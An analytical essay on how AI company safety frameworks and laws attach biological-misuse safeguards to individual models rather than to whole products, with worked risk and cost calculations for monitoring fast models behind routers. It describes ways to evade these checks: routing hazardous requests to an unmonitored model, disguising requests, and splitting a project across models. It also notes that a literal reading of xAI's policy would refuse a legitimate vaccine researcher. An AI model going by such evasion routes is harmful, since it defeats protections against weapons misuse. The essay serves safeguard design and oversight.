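Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come closest to a rule for whole products. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "usage of product surfaces" or stolen weights. Claude users can choose among several models from a menu, so a convincing argument would have to cover all of them. The developer could still argue that the weakest model needs no classifier. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known types of weapon but doesn't guarantee it.

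OpenAI may change its wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023. OpenAI's stated reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) were about cyberattacks and containing models during development, so the biological trigger may stay the same. The April 2025 version still seems to be in force, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to it in September when applying a threshold.

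### Filters triggered by the request

xAI (2026) published the current version of its policy on 30 June. It describes two triggers for biological safeguards, and both depend on what the user asks. Its models apply "heightened safeguards" to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. Separately, xAI uses classifiers to verify safety "when a model is queried regarding topics of" CBRN risk.

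The two triggers catch different requests. Someone who asks for detailed laboratory help growing a live virus, without explaining why, hasn't shown any intent to make a weapon, but the topic filter should still check the request. If xAI relied on intent alone, its safeguards would work mainly on people who revealed their intent.

xAI is less careful about dual-use work. It trains and instructs its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Taken literally, this would have Grok refuse a vaccine researcher who openly described the research. xAI presumably means something narrower, but the policy has no counterpart to OpenAI's three bands that would explain where the line falls.

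The topic trigger comes close to attaching safeguards to request content, because it applies to queries to "a model" whether or not that model has reached a threshold. But the policy covers xAI's "frontier AI models, such as Grok", so a small model might be outside it. xAI also promises the filters only "as appropriate", and may give consumers and business customers different controls. A check in the Grok app therefore doesn't guarantee the same check for a developer using the API.

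Some evidence suggests that xAI uses such a filter. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) that its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The word "direct" matters because a careful attacker would disguise the request. xAI didn't give a recall figure, and an input filter doesn't catch dangerous detail that appears only in the answer.

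The card's other results cover harmful requests in general. Grok 4.20 broke xAI's policy on almost none of the chat requests, and on no more than 2% when testers added a jailbreak. On a test of harmful tasks that require the model to act through tools, it broke the policy 30% of the time. Good results from an input filter in chat may therefore be weak evidence of how safe the same model is when it carries out a long task. The card also covers only Grok 4.20, so it can't show whether the filter still applies when a user switches to another Grok model.

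Google's framework gives even less detail about traffic. It lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among the measures Google may use, but doesn't specify which Gemini traffic a biological filter must screen. A user who switches from a larger Gemini model to a faster one can't tell from the framework whether the same filter still applies.

Anthropic ties safeguards to both models and content at CB-2, its threshold for help with new types of weapon. Once an AI system reaches this threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to "an expanded set of potential use cases", so the model's ability triggers safeguards on a wider range of content. Fable 5's broad biology classifiers are an early example, although Anthropic added them without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

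### Training compute as the legal trigger

The laws first classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's and New York's laws set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. For a model with 20 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

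6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a fifth of the EU's figure. Training a model with 200 billion weights on the same text would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU presumption but less than a fifth of the American figure. One product could easily contain models above and below each threshold.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

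The compute figure creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can choose to designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria that include its abilities and its number of users. The number of users could matter for a fast model, which may be both the least capable model in a product and the most widely used.

Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess for models with systemic risk: CBRN weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter's definition of the CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), one of the frameworks METR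 hosts, uses the same wording, and xAI's policy also adopts the chapter's terminology.

The chapter requires safeguards that suit the model's risks and remain effective under adversarial pressure. Its examples include refusal training and the monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs. A company could therefore comply without a biological classifier if its other measures were good enough.

The code requires less of a company for models it calls "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick capability tests, except by a negligible margin, and must have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk. The company can then, for example, skip independent external evaluation.

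That last condition makes it harder to remove safeguards from a fast model and still claim it is as safe as the strong one. Suppose a company found its strong model acceptable partly because a classifier reads all its traffic. If the fast model has no classifier, the company has to explain why this doesn't raise the risk. Much lower ability could be a good explanation, but a slightly lower test score would not.

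California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This includes the risk of a single incident that involves a frontier model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

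SB 53 leaves developers to define their own thresholds and safeguards. It doesn't prescribe a classifier or set a threshold for biological ability. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its published framework, so a developer's obligations depend largely on how it words that document. Anthropic notes that it addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of SB 53.

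New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish and follow a framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed also covered some models made by *distillation*, in which a company trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Companies often make fast models this way. Such a rule can cover a small model even if its own training used little compute, so it suits products with several models better than a compute threshold alone.

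### A virus question sent to a fast model

Suppose a product has a strong model above its company's biological threshold and a fast model that the company tested and found to be below it. The fast model's training used 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A user asks for detailed laboratory help growing a live virus, and the router sends the request to the fast model. The table shows the result if each policy or law applied to this product.

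| Text | What triggers the duty | Must the company check the request? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A system that reaches High | No, as OpenAI has applied the rule |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model that reaches a tracked or critical level | No, unless the fast model counts as a version of the strong one |
| Anthropic's policy | An AI system past a threshold | Unclear, but the company must disclose the fast model's safeguards |
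| xAI's policy | A request about CBRN topics or showing intent | Yes, if the policy covers the fast model |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | No, unless the Commission designates the fast model |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer with a frontier model | Only if its published framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Only if its published framework requires it |

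The unclear cases depend on what counts as one system. If Anthropic's "AI system" means everything a user can reach through the Claude app, the app has passed the threshold whichever model answers, but if it means a single model, the fast model hasn't passed it. Anthropic's past practice supports the single-model reading, since Haiku 4.5 launched without the classifiers that Sonnet 4.5 had. OpenAI's term "covered systems" is ambiguous in the same way, and GPT-5's published safeguards also support the narrower reading.

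If the fast model were larger and took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, European law would then presume systemic risk, even though the company's own tests put the model below its biological threshold. The provider would have to assess the risk and reduce it if necessary, but could still decide that refusal training was enough. The same model would remain below California's compute threshold.

Under all of these policies and laws, a company has essentially the same duties whether a router chooses the model or users pick the fast one from a menu. That seems reasonable for a determined attacker, who can pick from a menu as easily as the router can. It is less reasonable when the company advertises its strong model's safeguards and sends many users' questions to a different model.

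### Why drafters chose models, and what critics object to

When safeguards are attached to a model, a company can run a fixed set of tests before release, record the scores and decide which safeguards the model needs. An auditor can later check that the tests were done and the safeguards were running. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the basic idea as an if-then commitment. Before the company has a finished product it wants to sell, it states what it will do if a model becomes dangerous.

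Training compute is even easier to verify. The developer can estimate it before training ends, and a regulator can check the estimate without a biosecurity laboratory. A compute threshold also exempts most small companies, which rarely train models that large. Anthropic argues in its policy for sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

Compliance with a duty based on content is harder to check. Two reviewers can disagree about whether a prompt shows intent, and a company could claim to filter CBRN topics while using a filter that catches very little. xAI's policy doesn't require a minimum recall, so it would be difficult to show that the company had violated the policy.

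Thresholds involve more judgement than the if-then form suggests. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* reports that Anthropic acknowledges growing uncertainty in measuring capability thresholds, particularly in biology. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a broadly favourable review, objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

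About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the company's conclusions were right. A company could run every required test, wrongly conclude that a fast model was harmless, and still pass such a review.

Compute is a poor measure of biological ability because better data and training methods let companies get more ability from the same number of operations. Models under a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable over time. The threshold also doesn't account for reasoning effort. It is still useful for deciding which companies deserve scrutiny, but much less useful for deciding which requests in a product need a check.

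For products with routers, the most important objection is that nearly all these tests cover one model at a time. A user could plan a project with the strong model, asking only questions that its safeguards allow, and then ask the fast one for the hazardous details. The fast model might give little uplift alone but considerably more in that combination. Google's evaluations do account for the systems people are likely to build with a model, and Anthropic's "product surfaces" standard could cover the combination. Neither company's policy explicitly requires testing several models from the same product together.

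Auditors could also measure content rules more precisely than xAI's vague policy wording suggests. They could send the same 200 hazardous test requests to every model in a product and count how many the safeguards caught. If the safeguards caught 190 on the strong model and 20 on the fast one, the gap would be obvious without anyone having to agree on how capable the fast model was. OpenAI already publishes recall figures for its monitors, so such measurement is practical. The auditors would need specialists to write and label the requests, and would have to keep the requests secret so that companies couldn't train their filters on them.

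A policy or law could combine the two approaches by requiring the same biological check on every model in a product once any of them crosses the capability threshold. A company with only weak models would have no new duty. In the virus example, the fast model would need the check because the product also contains a strong one.

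## A worked calculation of the risk and cost of each design

Companies publish figures on how well their monitors work, but not on how many hazardous requests reach each of their models. A simple calculation with labeled assumptions can still show when the choice between the two designs matters. In the examples below, monitoring a fast model as well as a strong one reduces the remaining risk by 0% to 80%. The reduction depends mostly on how much the fast model would help an attacker and whether the attacker can choose that model.

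### The formula

For a product with several models:

remaining risk = sum over models of (share of hazardous requests answered) × (uplift) × (1 − share caught by the monitor)

A remaining risk of 1 means that the strong model answers every hazardous request with no monitor. Uplift is 1 for the strong model and 0 for a model that adds nothing to an internet search. (Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 used a ratio instead, so a useless model would have scored 1.0×.)

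| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests answered by the strong model | 70% | Assumed |
| Hazardous requests answered by the fast model | 30% | Assumed |
| Uplift from the strong model | 1 | Sets the scale |
| Uplift from the fast model | 0.1 or 1 | Assumed |
| Share caught by the topical classifier | 0.960 | OpenAI's test for ChatGPT agent, reused for GPT-5 |
| Share caught by the reasoning monitor | 0.838 | The same, on a deliberately hard set |

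If the two tiers make their errors independently, together they catch 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804 of hazardous requests and miss 0.196.

If the two test figures are right, the combined miss rate must be between 16.2% and 20.2%, whether or not the two tiers' misses are independent. A request gets through if either tier misses it. If the tiers never missed the same request, their misses would add up to 4.0% + 16.2% = 20.2%. If the reasoning monitor also missed everything that the topical classifier missed, the total would be 16.2%.

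The bigger doubt is whether those figures apply to real attacks. The true miss rate could be lower, because the monitor's test was unusually hard and the system checks a conversation several times. Two independent checks would both miss a request only about 4% of the time (0.196²), but a request that gets past one check will probably get past the next.

The miss rate could also be higher. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sophisticated users may well succeed more often than the monitor's 84% catch rate suggests. If 5% of hazardous requests came from people who could evade every layer, as the UK AI Security Institute once did with GPT-5, the miss rate would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.196 = 0.236. The risk would rise by more than this calculation shows if the same people were the best at using the answers, because the formula averages uplift and catch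 rates separately.

### When a router chooses the model

Suppose the fast model has no monitor and a tenth of the strong model's uplift:

strong model: 0.70 × 1 × 0.196 = 0.137

fast model: 0.30 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.030

remaining risk: 0.137 + 0.030 = 0.167

If the company monitors the fast model too, that model's part falls to 0.30 × 0.1 × 0.196 = 0.006. The total is then 0.143, about 14% less.

Now suppose the two models give equal uplift. Without a monitor, the fast model contributes 0.30 × 1 × 1 = 0.300, and the total is 0.437. With a monitor, it contributes 0.30 × 1 × 0.196 = 0.059, and the total is 0.196, about 55% less.

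In the first example, 82% of the remaining risk comes from requests that the strong model's monitor misses. Improving that monitor to catch 90% would reduce the total from 0.167 to 0.100, much more than extending the existing monitor to the fast model would. If the models are equal, the same improvement reduces the total only from 0.437 to 0.370, and extending the monitor is much better.

The formula leaves out refusal training, but this doesn't affect the percentages if training prevents the same share of dangerous answers on both models. For example, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking violated OpenAI's biology policy on 4.3% of difficult prompts resembling real traffic. If the fast model's rate were the same, every term in the sum would shrink by the same factor.

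But training can work much less well on a fast model. On OpenAI's harder synthetic prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant's training failed about 2.8 times as often as GPT-5.5 Thinking's. If a fast model gave a tenth of the uplift per answer but 2.8 times as many dangerous answers, its effective uplift would be 0.28. Monitoring it would then reduce the total by about 30% instead of 14%.

### When the attacker chooses the model

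A router spreads hazardous requests across models, but an attacker with a menu can send all of them to whichever model helps most after the monitor has done its work. On the strong model the attacker can expect 1 × 0.196. On an unmonitored fast model with relative uplift *r*, the attacker can expect *r* × 1. The fast model is therefore the weak point only if:

*r* > 0.196

Monitoring the fast model reduces the risk from an attacker who chooses well only if the fast model's relative uplift exceeds the miss rate of the strong model's monitor. Below that level, the attacker is already using the strong model. Above it, the remaining risk is *r* before the company monitors the fast model and 0.196 afterwards.

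| Relative uplift of the fast model | Who chooses | Risk with only the strong model monitored | Risk with both monitored | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Router | 0.167 | 0.143 | 14% |
| 0.10 | Attacker | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0% |
| 0.45 | Router | 0.272 | 0.163 | 40% |
| 0.45 | Attacker | 0.450 | 0.196 | 57% |
| 1.00 | Router | 0.437 | 0.196 | 55% |
| 1.00 | Attacker | 1.000 | 0.196 | 80% |

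A better monitor on the strong model makes the other models matter more. OpenAI reported 94.8% recall for GPT-5.6's monitor, which is a miss rate of 0.052. At that rate, an unmonitored model becomes the weak point if it gives even a nineteenth of the strong model's uplift. If a company keeps improving its best model's monitor but leaves the other models uncovered, the improvements will eventually stop helping, at least against attackers who choose which model to use.

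This assumes that attackers know which model is best for them. Most of them probably don't, and some will pick the model with the most impressive name. The figure for a product with a menu will therefore probably fall between the router and attacker rows, closer to the attacker row for people who experiment patiently.

### What relative uplift might be

The best public estimate of Sonnet 4's uplift relative to Opus 4's comes from Anthropic's trial of the two models. Sonnet 4 raised the average score by 17 percentage points over the internet-only group and Opus 4 raised it by 38, so the relative uplift is 17 ÷ 38 = 0.45.

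That is more than twice 0.196. If the Opus 4 classifiers missed requests at the rate OpenAI's test figures imply, an attacker choosing between the two models would have got more help from Sonnet 4. This is only an illustration, because it combines one company's miss rate with another's models, and the trial was small. If the Sonnet 4 group had averaged 10 points less, which is within its 11-point margin, relative uplift would have been close to 0.196. But 0.45 could also be too low, because the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4.

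Relative uplift also depends on the task. On Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons, the same two models tied. A year later, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, read Anthropic's results as showing Opus 5 marginally ahead of Mythos 5 on virology. He suggests that virology tests consist of separate steps on which a bigger model has little advantage. But Anthropic considers Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 at long research tasks. Relative uplift could therefore be close to 1 for a novice who needs help fixing a failed experiment, and much lower for a team that wants a model to run a whole project. A company deciding whether to monitor a model should use the highest relative uplift for any serious kind of misuse, since an average could understate the risk.

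A model's test scores are a poor substitute for uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet. On eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best work.

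If novices can't get the strong model's best work, its advantage over a fast model shrinks in their hands, and *r* is higher than you would estimate from the two models' scores. *r* could instead be lower if it takes more skill to get good answers out of a weak model. Zhang and colleagues' study can't settle this, because participants could use o3, the smaller o4-mini and several other models together. That is realistic, but the formula requires each model's contribution separately. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. Much of that information may have been allowed, so the figure isn't a miss rate, but it is a reason for caution in assuming that safeguards catch 80%.

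All these results come from work on paper or a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in dual-use synthetic biology, objects that benchmarks in general don't test whether novices can apply a model's answers during long, complex tasks. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and often had 10 or fewer participants. Anthropic has also said that it isn't sure how uplift in its tests translates to the real world. If practical skill is the main obstacle, both models' real uplift could be small. That would lower the absolute risk of either design without necessarily changing *r*.

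Adding up average uplift also hides which answers matter. In planning the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI identified *critical steps*, where failure would significantly slow an attacker or stop the attempt and where, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, AI could play a central part. One missed request about a critical step could do more harm than many missed requests about easier steps. A fast model with low average uplift might still be good at a critical step.

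### What a lower bound can prove

Capability tests like OpenAI's give only a lower bound on what a model can do. They can show that a fast model is dangerous enough to need a monitor, but a poor result doesn't rule that out.

Part of the problem is that companies often test versions of a model without refusal training, so that refusals don't hide its ability. Those versions can be worse at the task. In SecureBio's results in the GPT-5 system card, gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7% on the human pathogens test, while its version without refusal training scored 42.9%. That gap was more than twice the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3. Anthropic had also found that the final versions of the Claude 4 models scored higher on one of its long virology tasks than the versions it had tested without safeguards.

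Easy tests cause a different error. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. If a fast model scores 95% and a strong one 97%, *r* looks too high because the test can't measure how much better the strong one would be at something harder.

Because *r* is a ratio, underrating both models by the same proportion leaves it unchanged. Underrating the fast model by more is dangerous because it makes *r* too low, and this can easily happen if testers spend most of their time on the flagship. Suppose a company measures *r* at 0.1 but thinks the true value could be up to three times as high. The upper value, 0.3, is above the threshold of 0.196. To leave the fast model unmonitored with the same allowance for error, the company would need a measured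 value below about 0.065.

A small chance of a large error can outweigh the most likely result. Suppose there is an 80% chance that *r* is 0.1 and a 20% chance that it is 0.6. If an attacker chooses the model and knows the true value, the expected risk with only the strong model monitored is:

0.8 × 0.196 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.276

Monitoring both models reduces this by 29%, to 0.196, even though the most likely value of *r* gives no reduction. The uncertainty matters less with a router, because the risk then rises in proportion to *r* and only the average value of *r* matters. Here the average is 0.2, so monitoring the fast model removes about twice as much risk as it would if *r* were known to be 0.1.

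### The cost of a million conversations

Suppose a product handles a million conversations and 2% of them, or 20,000, are about biology. The topical classifier catches 96% of those, or 19,200. If its precision of 0.737 holds, the total it sends to the reasoning monitor is:

19,200 ÷ 0.737 ≈ 26,050

About 6,850 of these aren't about biology. That is 0.7% of the 980,000 other conversations.

The 2% is an assumption, but it is plausible because Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the model's classifiers for all subjects combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Biology's true share could be higher than the share that triggered the biology classifiers, because they let many ordinary health questions through. ChatGPT's users may also ask about biology more often than Anthropic's, many of whom are programmers.

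The precision figure is less likely to hold, because false alarms make up more of the flags when biology is rarer in the traffic. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.7% and changes only biology's share of the traffic.

| Biology's share of traffic | Biology conversations flagged | Other conversations flagged | Sent to the second tier | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as in a programming tool | 1,920 | 6,980 | 8,900 | 22% |
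| 2% | 19,200 | 6,850 | 26,050 | 74% |
| 20%, as in a study app for science students | 192,000 | 5,590 | 197,590 | 97% |

OpenAI didn't publish how much of the sample behind its 0.737 figure was about biology. If it was 10%, the false-alarm rate must have been about 3.8%. A product with 2% biology would then send about 56,500 conversations to the second tier instead of 26,050.

Even that is less than 6% of the traffic, which is why companies use two tiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such *cascades* to work from 2001 on finding objects in images, where a first layer that took little computation rejected most of the negative examples and left the heavier computation for ambiguous ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use a cheaper, weaker model for the first tier, because that tier only passes on what it flags instead of refusing it. But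 the second tier never checks what the first one misses.

In one of the Claude systems, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic cost 1 unit, the cascade would cost 0.33 units for the first classifier and 0.10 for the second, so the first would account for about 77% of the total. In a system like that, making the first classifier more sensitive adds fairly little to the total cost.

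*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for what a monitor costs, based mainly on the text it reads and writes:

cost = (tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written)

Suppose each check reads 2,000 tokens. The topical classifier costs $0.10 per million tokens read and writes almost nothing. The reasoning monitor costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and writes 600 tokens per check. All these numbers are assumptions, but a tenfold price difference between small and large models is realistic.

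topical classifier: 1,000,000 conversations × $0.0002 = $200

reasoning monitor: 26,050 conversations × $0.005 ≈ $130

The cascade would cost about $330 per million conversations in total, compared with $5,000 if the reasoning monitor read every conversation. If the system checked each conversation 10 times, the cascade would cost about $3,300 per million, or a third of a cent per conversation.

Suppose the fast model handles 60% of all conversations but only 30% of the hazardous ones. With one check per conversation, a model-scoped system that covers only the strong model would cost about $130, and a content-scoped system would cost $330. The extra $200 reduces the remaining risk by 14% if the router chooses the model and the fast model gives a tenth of the strong model's uplift, or by 55% if the two models give equal uplift. At that price, computing cost is a weak reason to leave the fast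 model out. This is consistent with the small share of computing that Anthropic's newer classifiers need.

False alarms that reach users could be a stronger reason to scan fewer models. If the reasoning monitor wrongly blocks 1% of the conversations it reads, it will block about 260 harmless conversations in a million, around 160 of them on the fast model. A classifier as broad as Fable 5's at launch, which sent nearly half of a set of health questions to a weaker model, might affect nearly 10,000. A company would therefore gain more from making its second tier accurate than from scanning fewer models.

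All these estimates treat requests separately, and checks on single requests can miss harm spread over several requests or models. Checking more text together costs more. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, if a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every message, the amount of text it reads grows with the square of the number of messages, provided the messages are about equally long. In a conversation of 20 messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 20 messages. One that starts again each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210, or 10.5 times as many. A company can limit the extra cost by rereading only the conversations that the first tier has flagged, or by using a cheap model to reread them. The same paper cites earlier research in which monitors that followed a sequence of messages remained strong even on cheap models.
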